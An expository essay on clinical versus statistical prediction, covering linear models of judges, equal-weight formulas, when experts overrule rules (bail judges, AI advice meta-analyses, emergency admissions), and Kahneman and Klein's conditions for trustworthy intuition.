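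A later review, *The Success of Linear Bootstrapping Models* (Kaufmann and Wittmann, 2016), covered 35 studies of tasks that resemble real decisions, excluding studies in which the judges received feedback. Overall, the models were again more accurate than the judges, with no clear sign that their advantage depended on whether the judges were experts. Results varied a good deal between tasks. In one study, clinicians who estimated people's IQ from their responses to the Rorschach ink-blot test were more accurate than their models, by .14 and .17. But students doing the same task were more accurate than their models by .19, so the clinicians' long experience can't have been the reason. With 30 cases and ten cues, the models' weights can't have been very stable.

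Robert Libby's 1976 study of bank lending seemed a clear exception until Goldberg reanalyzed it. Libby asked 43 loan officers to use five financial ratios to predict which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. The officers classified 74 percent of the firms correctly and their models 72 percent, and 77 percent of the officers did better than their own model. Goldberg noticed that many of the ratios had very lopsided distributions. When he rescaled them to reduce the effect of extreme values and fitted the models again, 72 percent of the models did better than the officers. The officers had presumably been treating an enormous ratio as merely a very good one, a sensible judgment that the models could capture once the ratios were rescaled.

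### What a low C can hide

C measures only one kind of tacit knowledge. Suppose a loan officer has a good feel for how much debt matters compared with cash in hand but can't put a number on either. If that feel is right, the officer's judgments will closely follow the best weighted sum, and this skill will be counted in G. A model of the officer would then supply the weights the officer couldn't state, and C could be zero even though the officer can't explain a single decision.

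Experts' accounts of their own methods are unreliable. Larrick and Feiler (2015), in *Expertise in Decision Making*, note that researchers who tried to build experts' judgment into computer systems had to use several techniques because the experts' reports were often incomplete or wrong. So a low C is evidence against the claim that no simple formula could capture what the expert knows, but not against the more modest claim that the expert knows more than they can tell.

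C also cannot reflect anything that the study kept from the judge. Goldberg's psychologists never met the patients, so they could not use anything they might have noticed in a patient's manner. Reducing a case to a written list may even make experts less accurate. Larrick and Feiler describe a 2004 experiment by Kulatunga-Moruzi, Brooks and Norman, who presented skin conditions to doctors as a photograph, as an accurate list of everything visible in the photograph, or as the list followed by the photograph. The least experienced doctors did better if they read the list before seeing the photograph. Family doctors and dermatologists did worse with the list, whether or not they saw the photograph afterwards. If that is typical, experts will tend to perform below their best in studies that give everyone the same written cues.

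There is also a statistical reason for caution. If much of the outcome is luck, even someone who reads patterns perfectly can't get C close to 1, and random variation in their judgments lowers it further, as it seems to have done with Goldberg's psychologists. A fixed set of weights also poorly describes someone who relies on one cue today and a roughly interchangeable one tomorrow, a limitation that Karelaia and Hogarth acknowledge.

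A weighted sum can closely reproduce a person's judgments even if the person never adds anything up, which limits what we can infer from the formula about how experts think. It doesn't mean the experts were more accurate than measured, because r, the correlation between their judgments and the outcomes, already reflects all the knowledge they used, including any they couldn't put into words.

### Weights chosen at random

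Robyn Dawes, a colleague of Goldberg's in Oregon, at first gave much the same explanation for the success of these models. In 1971 he wrote that experts follow valid principles, but poorly, and that the model extracts those principles. A year later he quoted that passage and added "I was wrong" in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (Dawes, 1972).

Dawes had changed his mind after a test that he had earlier thought too absurd to try. He and a research assistant built 10,000 formulas for each set of data. The assistant kept the direction of each cue, so that a better exam score always counted in a student's favour, but drew the size of each weight at random. Dawes and Bernard Corrigan published the comparison in 1974, and the figures below are the validities that Dawes gave in 1979.

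| Prediction | Judges | Models of judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to outcomes, tested on new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | .28 | .31 | .30 | .34 | .46 |
| Illinois grades, by Illinois students | .33 | .50 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Illinois grades, by Oregon students | .37 | .43 | .51 | .60 | .57 |
| Faculty ratings of Oregon graduate students | .19 | .25 | .39 | .48 | .38 |
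| Values of ellipses | .84 | .89 | .84 | .97 | not given |

On average, the random formulas did about as well as the models of the judges and at least as well as the judges themselves. Formulas that gave every cue the same weight did even better. The judges' weights evidently reflected no special knowledge of how much each cue should count.

That doesn't refute the explanation from inconsistency. Kahneman and Klein (2009) write in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* that the only plausible explanation of Goldberg's result is that human judgments are noisy enough to seriously reduce their validity. The equation supports them, but Rs would also be low for a judge who faithfully followed a complicated pattern unrelated to the outcome. To tell that apart from scatter, a researcher needs repeated judgments of the same cases. Goldberg cites a decade of work in which a weighted sum typically predicted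 a judge's responses about as well as the judge's own reliability allowed, so scatter probably accounts for most of the judges' departures from the formula. Inconsistency therefore explains why the copy beats the judge, and the random formulas show that almost any other set of weights with the right signs would have done so too.

Dawes calls a formula improper if its weights come from anything other than a statistical fit to the outcomes. A model of a judge is therefore improper, and so is a formula with equal or random weights. In his best-known example, Dawes and a colleague took records from 42 couples and subtracted the rate of arguments from the rate of lovemaking. Of the 30 couples who called themselves happily married, 28 made love more often than they argued, and all 12 unhappy couples argued more often than they made love. In a later group of 27, the difference had a correlation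 of .40 with happiness, although neither rate was a significant predictor by itself. Harford (2026), in *The surprising power of simple predictions*, passes on a warning to ask couples about happiness before they start counting, because one woman decided to file for divorce after looking at her totals.

### Why the exact weights matter so little

Two formulas with different weights often rank cases in much the same order. Suppose one person counts exam scores double and another counts grades double. If exam scores and grades are unrelated, the two totals still have a correlation of .80. If scores and grades have a correlation of .50, as useful predictors often do, the totals have a correlation of .93. A statistician's exact weights therefore predict only a little better than a judge's badly wrong ones.

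Equal weights also benefit from the way that errors in separate cues cancel when somebody adds them up. If there are m cues on a common scale, with correlations to the outcome that add up to S and an average correlation of a with one another, their plain sum has a validity of

S / √(m + m(m − 1)a)

Four cues with a validity of .30 each are not much use alone, but if their average correlation with one another is .20, the sum of their standardized scores has a validity of 1.2/√6.4, or about .47.

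The ellipses in the last row of the table show that simply adding cues can predict well even when the cues interact. Yntema and Torgerson (1961) gave each ellipse a value based on its size, shape and greyness, using a formula in which every cue multiplied the others. The effect of each cue therefore depended on the other two, as the readers of personality profiles believed was true of their scales. People practised with feedback after every trial, and their estimates had a validity of .84. A plain sum of the three cues reached .97.

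Measurement error makes addition work even better. If students succeed only when their ability and motivation both pass some threshold, a chart based on perfect measures would show a sharp corner between success and failure. Dawes and Mark Gold showed that the corner becomes rounder as the measures get less accurate, until the boundary is close to the straight line that a weighted sum produces. A clinician may be right that two traits interact and still gain nothing from knowing it, because the test scores are too inaccurate for the interaction to show.

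All this holds only under certain conditions. Someone, usually an expert, has to know whether a higher value on each cue is a good or a bad sign. The cues must be on a common scale, or a test scored in hundreds will outweigh grades that run from 0 to 4. A higher value on a cue should also point the same way whatever the values of the other cues, which Dawes calls conditional monotonicity. Body temperature would fail this test as a sign of health, since both high and low values are bad, but recoding it as distance from normal would fix the problem. Finally, once every cue is scored so that higher is better, the cues should not have strong negative correlations with one another. In the example with exam scores and grades, a correlation of −.50 between them would lower the correlation between the two totals to .50, and the choice of weights would begin to matter.

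The number of past cases matters too, and Dawes says fitted weights need about 15 or 20 per cue before they do better than equal weights on new cases. The Illinois data had 90 students and ten cues, and equal weights did better there. Goldberg's data had 861 patients and 11 scales, and fitted weights did much better than equal weights, at .46 against .34. Goldberg's own five-scale rule came close to the fitted formula at .44, though he had the diagnoses to help him choose the scales. Choosing the scales made far more difference than weighting them, which fits Dawes and Corrigan's remark that "the whole trick is to know what variables to look at" and then how to add.

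Critics, including a university vice-president who spoke to Dawes, replied that the researchers had used poor judges. But only 5 of Goldberg's 29 psychologists did better than a formula that weighted all 11 scales equally, and none of the Illinois students predicted grades better than an equal-weight formula. In Libby's study, the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities was enough to classify 80 percent of the firms correctly, and 9 of the 43 loan officers did better.

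A dean objected to using a formula for graduate admissions at Oregon because its validity was only about .4 and the committee's about .2, and "twice nothing is nothing." Dawes replied that accounting for 16 percent of the variation is better than accounting for 4 percent, and asked why anyone supposed that the other 84 percent was predictable. The dean's reasoning is common but mistaken. A formula that predicts poorly may still predict as well as the available facts allow, so its weakness is not evidence that a person could do better. The committee's figure is less certain than the formula's, because usable ratings existed for only 23 of the 111 students.

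### Seeing what matters and combining it badly

Inconsistency can't explain every failure of expert judgment. Einhorn studied three pathologists' ratings of 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, all of whom died. The pathologists' overall ratings did not predict how long patients survived, and some were slightly correlated with survival in the wrong direction. A formula that used their ratings of separate features predicted survival modestly.

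In Kaufmann and Wittmann's review, the models of the pathologists were no more accurate than the pathologists themselves (the difference was −.01), so this result is not a case of a copy beating the original, though people sometimes cite it as one. The formula that worked took its weights from the survival times. In the lens model equation, the problem was G. The pathologists' weights bore almost no relation to the weights that predicted survival, so even applying them with perfect consistency gave useless predictions.

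The pathologists were rating how severe the disease looked, which a doctor might distinguish from how long the patient will live, though one would still expect worse disease to shorten life.

Dawes concludes from cases like this that people are much better at choosing and coding information than at combining it. He compares experts to chess grandmasters, who consider no more moves than weaker players do but know which ones are worth considering. If he is right, an expert's overall verdict can be the least useful thing the expert has to offer. The pathologists plainly knew how to read a slide, but anyone who tested only their verdicts would have concluded that they could see nothing of value in one. Their skill at reading slides was also no reason to trust their verdicts.

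## When experts overrule the formula

An expert can accept that a formula does better on average and still insist that this case is an exception. Often the expert senses that the formula will be wrong before being able to say why. Such claims are sometimes clearly correct, because every formula leaves out factors that can decide a case.

### The broken leg

Meehl took up the problem in a 1957 paper, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* Suppose a sociologist has an equation that predicts whether professors will go to the cinema on a given night, and it gives one professor a 90 percent probability. The sociologist then learns that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would abandon the 90 percent estimate. The equation has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that a sample of several hundred professors may not contain one.

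Meehl named four features that make the broken leg a good reason to overrule the equation. The break is an objective fact, which a doctor can confirm. Its effect is nearly certain. The effect does not depend on the other facts in the equation, since a broken leg keeps both shy and sociable professors at home. The prediction needs only common knowledge about legs, not a doubtful theory.

His contrasting example was a patient with a supposed mother problem. Two clinicians may disagree about whether the patient has such a problem. If the problem is real, it may not affect the outcome, or its effect may depend on much else about the patient. Predicting the outcome from the problem also requires a theory of personality that many psychologists reject.

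Meehl's broken-leg example supports tacit judgment less than it may seem to, because it justifies overruling the formula for a reason that can be stated in one sentence and that anyone can check. A hunch fails Meehl's first condition, since nobody can confirm a fact that the expert can't name. The hunch may still be right, but the only way to tell is to check the expert's track record.

### Experts who could see the answer

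In a yes-or-no prediction, overruling a formula is right only when the formula is wrong. If the formula is right 83 percent of the time, someone who overrules it at random will be right in 17 percent of the cases they overrule. To improve on the formula, an expert has to overrule it only in cases where it is wrong more than half the time.

In a 1984 study, Leli and Filskov tested how well clinicians could diagnose progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. They built a rule on one set of cases and tried it on another, where it was right 83 percent of the time. Working from the same test results, less experienced clinicians were right 63 percent of the time and experienced ones 58 percent. Other clinicians also saw the rule's conclusion and could choose whether to follow it. The less experienced of these were right 68 percent of the time and the experienced ones 75 percent.

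Seeing the rule's answer helped both groups, especially the experienced clinicians, but both would have done better to copy it. In every 100 cases, the experienced clinicians were wrong to depart from the rule 8 more times than they were right to, and the less experienced clinicians 15 more times. Goldberg's judges also did worse than his rule when they could see its answer.

In both experiments, the experts had only the test results that the rule used. They could interpret the scores differently, but they could not discover a fact that the rule left out, such as a broken leg. People who overrule formulas at work often have further information.

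### Judges and bail

In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large city in the mid-Atlantic United States, who decided 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. The judges decided which defendants could go free before trial, and by law they could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again.

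For each defendant, the judge received a report with two risk scores and a recommendation to release or detain. The report also contained facts the scores did not use, such as whether the defendant was homeless, the details of the charge, and any warning from a court officer about mental illness or a threat to a witness. Judges generally decided from this report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes. They overruled 12 percent of the algorithm's recommendations to release and 54 percent of its recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

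A judge may overrule a score out of leniency, without disagreeing about who is risky. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85 percent of defendants, they compared that judge's decisions with releasing the 85 percent with the lowest scores. The comparison is difficult because nobody knows how the defendants a judge jailed would have behaved if released.

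The researchers got around this by using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases more or less at random, so all the judges saw similar defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given score, so misconduct among the defendants they released was close to the rate for the whole group below that score. The researchers plotted misconduct against release rates for all the judges, fitted a line, and extended it to the point where a judge would release everyone in the group. They repeated this at different score cutoffs to estimate the algorithm's misconduct rate at each level of leniency.

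On average, the judges' decisions raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, compared with the algorithm. An estimated 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and an estimated 69 percent did worse than if they had released the same number of people at random. The second estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 points against 6 for the first. Of the defendants the judges released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested again, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if everybody had been released.

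The judges might have been pursuing a different goal, such as preventing violence, but the results were similar when the researchers counted only violent offenses or weighted each offense by its cost to society. Money bail is a bigger complication. The researchers counted defendants who could not pay it as detained, so what they treated as a judge's prediction depended partly on the defendant's ability to pay. The less accurate judges set money bail more often, and their results were worse among defendants who had paid it.

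About 10 percent of the judges did better than the algorithm. Luck doesn't seem to explain the differences between judges. Judges' performance in the earlier half of their cases correlated at .64 with their performance in the later half, after adjusting for statistical noise. Years of experience, a law degree and political party did not predict who would do well, but former police officers were less likely to be among the better judges.

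The better judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the weaker ones, and for defendants with similar recorded facts. The two groups seem to have differed in how they used information beyond those facts. Angelova and colleagues built a second algorithm that predicted the judges' own release decisions from the recorded facts, much as Goldberg had modeled his psychologists. The better judges were more accurate than this copy, and the weaker judges were less accurate. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, drug use and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges were also more likely to jail low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release.

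These explanations are tentative, partly because the "better" group included any judge whose estimated probability of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent. Even with about 600 cases per judge, most of the estimates were too imprecise to identify reliably which judges had the skill. A judge who feels sure of being skilled has far less evidence than these estimates used, since judges don't see how the people they jail would have behaved if released.

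### Advice from AI systems

Researchers have repeated this kind of comparison many times with AI systems in place of the formula. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. Each experiment measured how well people, the AI, and the two together performed. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person saw the AI's output and then made the final decision, so most of the experiments resemble Leli and Filskov's.

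The differences here are given as Hedges' g, which is roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). The loss was slightly larger when the task was to choose between set options (g = −0.27). Neither explaining the AI's answer nor stating its confidence made a significant difference.

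The result depended most on whether the person or the AI was better alone. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's (−0.54), and when people were better, the combination did better than either alone (+0.46). One of the experiments showed both patterns with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time on each of two tasks. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 percent of the time alone and 69 percent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. People classifying pictures of birds were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when to trust themselves, which would mean that overrides help most when they come from the people who need the formula least.

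The same researchers now run a version of the review that AI agents update automatically. By October 2026, it covered 420 papers on generative AI, nearly all of them absent from the earlier review (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026, *AutoAnalysis*). People with AI again did better than people alone (0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (−0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 results, because few of the experiments tested the AI alone. Results tended to be better where people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task.

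Holt's complaint about unprepared clinicians also applies to the participants in these experiments. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers in the first review and found that participants were told how their cases had turned out in only 10. A typical experiment had one session of about 30 cases and no practice. Without feedback, combinations of human and AI tended to do worse than the better of the two alone (−0.17), and with feedback they tended to do slightly better (+0.12), though neither figure is clearly different from zero. No experiment varied the feedback, so the difference may have other causes. Feedback could plausibly help, since people can hardly learn when to overrule an adviser if they never find out who was right, but long practice with it did not bring Goldberg's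 judges level with his rule.

People may also use advice better when they can discuss it. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) analyzed data from 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then in conversation with an AI model. People alone were right about 56 percent of the time, the stronger model, GPT-4o, was right 71 percent of the time, and people working with GPT-4o did better than either. People improved even on questions the AI could not answer by itself. In a second dataset, where people received the AI's advice and an explanation but could not reply, people with the AI did worse than people alone on every question the AI got wrong. A parole or bail score is also advice that the judge can't reply to.

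### Detecting knowledge that nobody wrote down

An expert who predicts less accurately than a formula may still have information the formula lacks. Suppose an outcome is the sum of two independent quantities, X and U, plus some noise. An algorithm has only X as input but uses it perfectly. An expert sees both quantities but notices only whether each is above or below average, and is somewhat inconsistent. The algorithm can easily be more accurate, yet the expert's forecasts contain information about U that no algorithm could extract from X.

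In *Auditing for Human Expertise*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023) devised a test for such information that does not require the expert to say what the information is. They applied it to 3,617 patients who came to three emergency departments with bleeding in the gut. Doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. Hospitals also have the Glasgow-Blatchford score, which adds up points for recorded facts such as blood pressure, pulse and haemoglobin. Alur and colleagues counted patients as needing admission if they received urgent treatment in hospital to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

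| Who decides | Patients admitted | Correct decisions | Admitted, of those who needed it | Sent home, of those who did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 2 | 73% | 66% | 97% | 43% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

An ordinary comparison of experts with a formula would consider only these figures, and by them the score is at least as good as the doctors. Guidelines allow doctors to send home patients who score 0 or 1. A hospital that sent all of those patients home and admitted everyone else would have admitted fewer people than the doctors did, and missed hardly any more of those who needed admission.

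The test asks whether the doctors could tell apart patients who look identical to the score. It has four steps:

1. Find pairs of patients who match on all nine facts that go into the score.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. On heads, swap the two admission decisions and leave the outcomes where they are.
3. Count the wrong decisions across all the pairs after the swaps.
4. Repeat the coin tosses 1,000 times, and see how often the shuffled decisions contain fewer errors than the real ones.

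If doctors use nothing relevant beyond the nine facts, it is a matter of chance which patient in a matched pair they admit. Shuffling will then reduce the errors about as often as it increases them. Statisticians write this assumption as

Y ⊥ Ŷ | X

which means that once the recorded facts X are known, the expert's decision Ŷ carries no further information about the outcome Y. If the real decisions beat almost all the shuffled ones, the assumption is probably false.

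A swap changes the number of errors only when the doctors admitted one patient and not the other, and only one of the two needed admission. Of 1,000 perfectly matched pairs, 44 were like this, and in 42 of those the doctors had admitted the right patient. Chance would give about 22, and the probability of getting 42 or more by chance is less than one in ten billion. The doctors were evidently responding to something outside the score. They might have considered whether a patient was taking blood thinners, which make bleeding worse and which the score does not include. The test gives the same result whether or not the doctors could have named what they were responding to.

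One weakness is that admission can affect the outcome. A patient in hospital may receive urgent treatment that a similar patient at home would not, and the study would then record that the first patient needed admission. A different specialist usually decided on the treatment, and the researchers could see which patients came back, which reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The test also detects only one kind of expertise, the ability to gather useful information beyond the recorded facts. Patients in a matched pair have the same recorded facts, so a doctor who combined those facts very well but noticed nothing else would show no skill on the test. If a doctor does show skill, the hospital could add the doctor's opinion to a formula as another cue, without giving the doctor the final decision.

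An expert's extra knowledge may not be worth consulting even when it is real. Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026), in *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, point out that information has practical value only if it can change a decision. Suppose that leaving a healthy person untreated is worth 5 points, treating a sick person is worth 1, and either mistake is worth 0. Treatment is then better only if the probability of disease is above 5/6, or about 83 percent. If a model estimates that probability at 30 percent and a radiologist's reading raises it to 70 percent, the radiologist has added a lot of information, but the right decision is still not to treat.

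They tested this with five radiologists who read 500 chest X-rays for five conditions, giving 25 combinations of radiologist and condition. The readings added substantial information to a model's predictions. When both kinds of correct decision were worth the same, the readings changed some decisions in all 25 combinations, but with the 5-to-1 values above, the readings changed no decisions in 18 of them. An expert can therefore pass Alur and colleagues' test and still have no good reason to overrule the formula in most cases.

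### Following a proven rule

In *Epistemology and the Psychology of Human Judgment*, Bishop and Trout state that statistical rules predict social outcomes at least as reliably as experts given the same evidence, and usually more reliably. They call this the Golden Rule of Predictive Modeling. An expert might accept it and propose to follow the statistical rule except when a case looks special.

Bishop and Trout reply that following a rule with exceptions is itself a method of prediction. We should judge that method by its accuracy over many cases, however convincing any single exception looks. Mistaken exceptions also look convincing at the time, which is why people make them. In the experiments by Goldberg and by Leli and Filskov, people who followed a rule but made their own exceptions were less accurate than the rule alone. Someone who knows this and has no record of outperforming the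 rule should follow it even when it seems wrong.

The argument is good, but it doesn't justify following a rule in every case. A real broken leg is evidence that was not included in the rule, so the Golden Rule does not cover it. Nobody in those experiments tried the stricter policy of overruling only for facts with Meehl's four features, and that policy might well do better than never overruling. The best bail judges are another exception, because they have a better record when they can overrule the algorithm than the algorithm has alone.

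The argument also applies only where there is a proven rule, meaning one that has been tested on past cases of the same kind. The bail algorithm and the Glasgow-Blatchford score meet that condition. No formula for AI risk does, so people who rely on their overall judgment of the danger, whether they think it large or small, are not rejecting a method known to work better. Bishop and Trout's objection therefore does not apply to them, though this does not show that their judgment is accurate.

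## When skill that cannot be put into words is real

When there is no proven rule, it matters whether the expert's judgment is any good. Researchers in Meehl's tradition mostly studied experts who turned out to be less skilled than they believed. Other psychologists started with people whose skill nobody doubted, such as chess masters, and tried to explain that skill.

### Intuition as recognition

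In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players to think aloud while they chose a move. The masters quickly found a few good moves, while novices, according to Larrick and Feiler, considered more moves with less sense of which were promising.

William Chase and Herbert Simon offered an explanation in 1973. They briefly showed players a chessboard, then asked them to recall where the pieces stood. Masters remembered more than novices when the position could have come from a real game, but had no advantage when the pieces were arranged randomly. Their advantage came from having learned to see familiar groups of pieces as single units, not from better memory in general. Chase and Simon estimated that a master can immediately recognize between 50,000 and 100,000 patterns, and that strong players need about ten years of serious play to learn them.

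Klein and two colleagues came to a similar view in 1986 after studying fire company commanders, who rarely have time to list their options and compare them. The researchers expected the commanders to compare two options, but the commanders usually thought of only one. A commander recognized the kind of fire, thought of an action that suited it, and imagined carrying it out. The commander gave the order if the action seemed likely to work, adjusted it if it had a flaw, and moved on to another option only if the flaw was hard to fix. Klein calls this recognition-primed decision making.

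Simon generalized the idea. A cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. In 1992 he wrote that intuition is "nothing more and nothing less than recognition." On this account, a nurse recognizes that a baby is seriously ill in much the same way that a small child recognizes a dog. The child can't list the features that distinguish dogs from cats, but those features exist, and the child has seen enough dogs to respond to them.

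That makes tacit skill less mysterious. It also limits the skill to people who have had a chance to learn what the signs look like and what follows them, because people can only recognize what they have met before.

### When to trust an intuition

Klein admired expert intuition, and Daniel Kahneman had spent much of his career running experiments in which intuition failed. They expected to disagree about many things, but after working together for several years, they found that they mostly agreed. They concluded that skilled intuition develops only when two conditions are met.

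The first is a high-validity environment, meaning a setting with stable links between cues that are identifiable in principle and later events. There are probably some signs that a burning building is about to collapse, but probably no public signs that a stock's price is about to rise, because traders who saw them would already have bid the price up. Outcomes in a high-validity environment can still be quite uncertain. A poker player can lose a hand after making the right bet, but right bets win more money over time.

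The second condition is an adequate opportunity to learn those links through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. Weather forecasters have this opportunity because they make predictions every day and know within 24 hours whether it rained. Larrick and Feiler report that when forecasters gave a 90 percent chance of rain, it rained 90 percent of the time. People in general are typically right about 70 percent of the time when they say they are 90 percent confident of a prediction.

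Years on the job are a poor measure of practice. The popular figure of 10,000 hours comes from counting how long people who became experts had practiced, and those people probably had more talent than most to begin with. Some chess grandmasters needed only 3,000 hours. Performance also levels off when the work stops being challenging, so thousands of hours of city driving don't prepare someone to race.

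The two conditions help to reconcile Klein's findings about experts with Meehl's. Kahneman and Klein argue that the studies comparing experts with formulas mostly took place in low-validity environments, where every cue is weak. A statistician is more likely than a clinician to detect a weak cue, and a formula applies it consistently. Kahneman and Klein add that none of those studies showed clinicians missing a highly valid cue that the formula used. People usually find such cues if they get enough practice and quick feedback.

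Even when conditions allow people to develop skill, they may not learn which cues matter. Baseball scouts had plenty of chances to learn which young players would succeed, yet they often overlooked important statistics and gave too much weight to a player's appearance.

Even real skill does not necessarily exceed what a formula can do. *The Importance of the Task in Analyzing Expert Judgment* (1997) reports that forecasts of temperature and precipitation were highly accurate. The forecasters did better than the forecasting model then in use, but only about as well as a linear regression. Accuracy depended much more on the task, temperature or precipitation, than on the forecaster.

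Sometimes we can tell whether an environment is predictable without looking at how well experts predict it, so testing the first condition need not be circular. If a formula predicts well from certain cues, those cues must be valid, and the argument about stock prices doesn't depend on any trader's record. In other cases, we can tell only after someone has scored experts' predictions for years, as happened with long-range political forecasts. Experts in that field also get slow and ambiguous feedback.

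### Why confidence is a poor guide

Kahneman had learned to distrust confidence as a young man in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training from field tests and an interview. He felt he knew each candidate and could predict how well they would do. Results from the training school showed the assessments had almost no validity, but he felt just as sure about the next candidate. He later called this the illusion of validity.

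According to Kahneman and Klein, confidence often depends on how well information fits together, whatever its quality. Several weak signs that agree, perhaps because they come from the same source, can make someone very confident. A wrong answer can also come to mind as easily as a right one. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents. About half of the students at universities such as Harvard and MIT got this wrong, as did about 90 percent at some less selective ones.

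Some professionals know their limits. Klein noticed that weather forecasters and engineers typically refuse to make judgments outside their field, and thought this was because they get clear feedback and face direct consequences for their mistakes. An observer can learn something from their confidence, but only because feedback has corrected it. An observer who doesn't know whether someone has had such feedback can't tell how far to trust that person's confidence.

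### Wicked environments

Feedback can also be prompt and plentiful but misleading. The psychologist Robin Hogarth calls such environments wicked. His best-known example is an early twentieth-century physician who often had a feeling that a hospital patient was about to develop typhoid. The physician checked by feeling the patient's tongue, then went on to the next patient without washing his hands. He was infecting the patients he suspected, so they did come down with typhoid.

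This physician had an excellent record of correct predictions, many cases and clear results, so he might have seemed to meet both of Kahneman and Klein's conditions. But a track record is good evidence of skill only if the prediction does not help to bring about the outcome. To expose the error, someone would have had to compare his predictions with what happened to patients he suspected but did not touch.

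Larrick and Feiler use the term more broadly, for feedback that is distorted, ambiguous or delayed. Managers see how the people they hired perform but not how the rejected applicants would have done, and bail judges have the same problem. An emergency doctor sees the immediate effect of a treatment but often not the long-term result, which later treatment also affects. People in these jobs get enough feedback to feel experienced but may never get the feedback that would show them their mistakes.

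### Skill in some tasks and not others

Shanteau (1992), in *Competence in experts*, argued that admirers and critics of expertise disagreed because they had studied different fields. Decision researchers had looked mainly at experts on human behavior, such as clinical psychologists, and cognitive scientists at experts in fields such as physics, where the subject matter stays the same. Kahneman and Klein give the occupations in which Shanteau found good and poor performance:

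| Performance | Occupations |
|---|---|
| Good | Livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters, insurance analysts |
| Poor | Stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors, intelligence analysts |
| Good at some tasks, poor at others | Nurses, physicians, auditors |

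Experts tended to do well when outcomes were predictable, they had plenty of experience and good feedback, and the thing they were judging did not change while they judged it.

The lists are a rough guide, partly because researchers in different fields set different standards. Klein and others who study experts at work often count someone as an expert if colleagues do, while researchers in Meehl's tradition compare people with the best available formula. An experienced clinician could easily pass the first test and fail the second. Colleagues' opinion is also the weaker test. Burgman and McBride report a study in which experts predicted how well they and their peers would answer sets of questions. The experts largely agreed about who was best, but their rankings were a poor guide to who did well.

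Another problem is that the lists sort people by occupation, and most occupations involve many tasks. Court judges are on the poor list, yet about 10 percent of the bail judges whom Angelova and colleagues studied did better than an algorithm. Shanteau and Dalgleish (2010), in *Expertise of Court Judges*, argue that expertise should be assessed task by task. Kahneman and Klein think the mixed pattern of the nurses, physicians and auditors is the usual one, and call it fractionated expertise. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and much worse at noticing signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. A financial analyst may be able to judge a company's commercial prospects but not whether its shares are underpriced.

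Experts and the people who consult them have trouble telling which tasks the experts are skilled at. Psychotherapists and intelligence analysts get regular feedback on some short-term judgments, so they have good reason to feel competent at making them. They may then feel equally competent to make long-term predictions about the same patient or conflict, even though they have had almost no feedback on such predictions. Their knowledge is real and makes them sound authoritative, but it may not help them predict the long term.

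### How interviewers drew out what nurses knew

Some nurses in intensive care units for newborns could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before blood tests came back positive. When researchers asked how, the nurses at first could not say. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter then interviewed them about particular babies and found cues and patterns, some of which were not in the nursing or medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so general medical training might have misled a nurse.

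The interviewers used the critical decision method, which Klein and colleagues developed in the 1980s. Experts' accounts of their general strategy are unreliable, so the interviewer asks about a single event. Militello (1995), in *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills*, used the method to study necrotizing enterocolitis, a bowel disease of premature babies that killed between 20 and 40 percent of those who developed it. Each interview lasted up to two hours and went through these steps:

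1. The nurse recalled a baby whom she or he had correctly suspected of developing the disease.
2. The nurse and the interviewer drew up a timeline of what happened.
3. The interviewer went back over the timeline, asking what the nurse had noticed, suspected and decided at each point.
4. The nurse described a case in which a similar hunch had been wrong, and another in which the nurse had missed the disease or mistaken it for something else.

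Militello then divided the accounts wherever a nurse's view of the situation had changed, which gave 117 segments, and recorded which cues went with each level of concern. Two people who independently coded a sample agreed well about the cues.

Textbooks usually listed the signs of the disease without separating early from late ones. The early signs are hard to interpret because most babies in intensive care show some of them at some point. Militello put together a rough set of rules from the interviews. One or two early signs in the gut, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, made an experienced nurse watch for more. If two or more of these occurred along with signs of infection, such as a change in color or more frequent pauses in breathing, the nurse would usually alert a doctor or senior nurse. If any late sign appeared, such as a hard or discolored abdomen, the nurse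 would call a doctor at once.

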